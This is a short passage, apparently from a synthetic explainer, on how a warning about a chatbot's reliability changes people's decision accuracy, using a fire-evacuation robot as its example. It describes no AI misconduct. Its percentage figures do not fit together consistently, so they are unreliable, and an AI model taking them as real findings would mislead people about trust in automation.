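The warning's effect on people's accuracy would depend on how often the chatbot was right when they disagreed with it. If it was right in 20% of disagreements, the warning would raise their accuracy from 45% to 63%. If it was right in half, accuracy would fall from 57.5% to 54%, and if it was right in 80%, accuracy would fall from 70% to 45%. The same warning could therefore protect people whose robot has an out-of-date floor plan but endanger people whose robot has correct information about which stairs are on fire.
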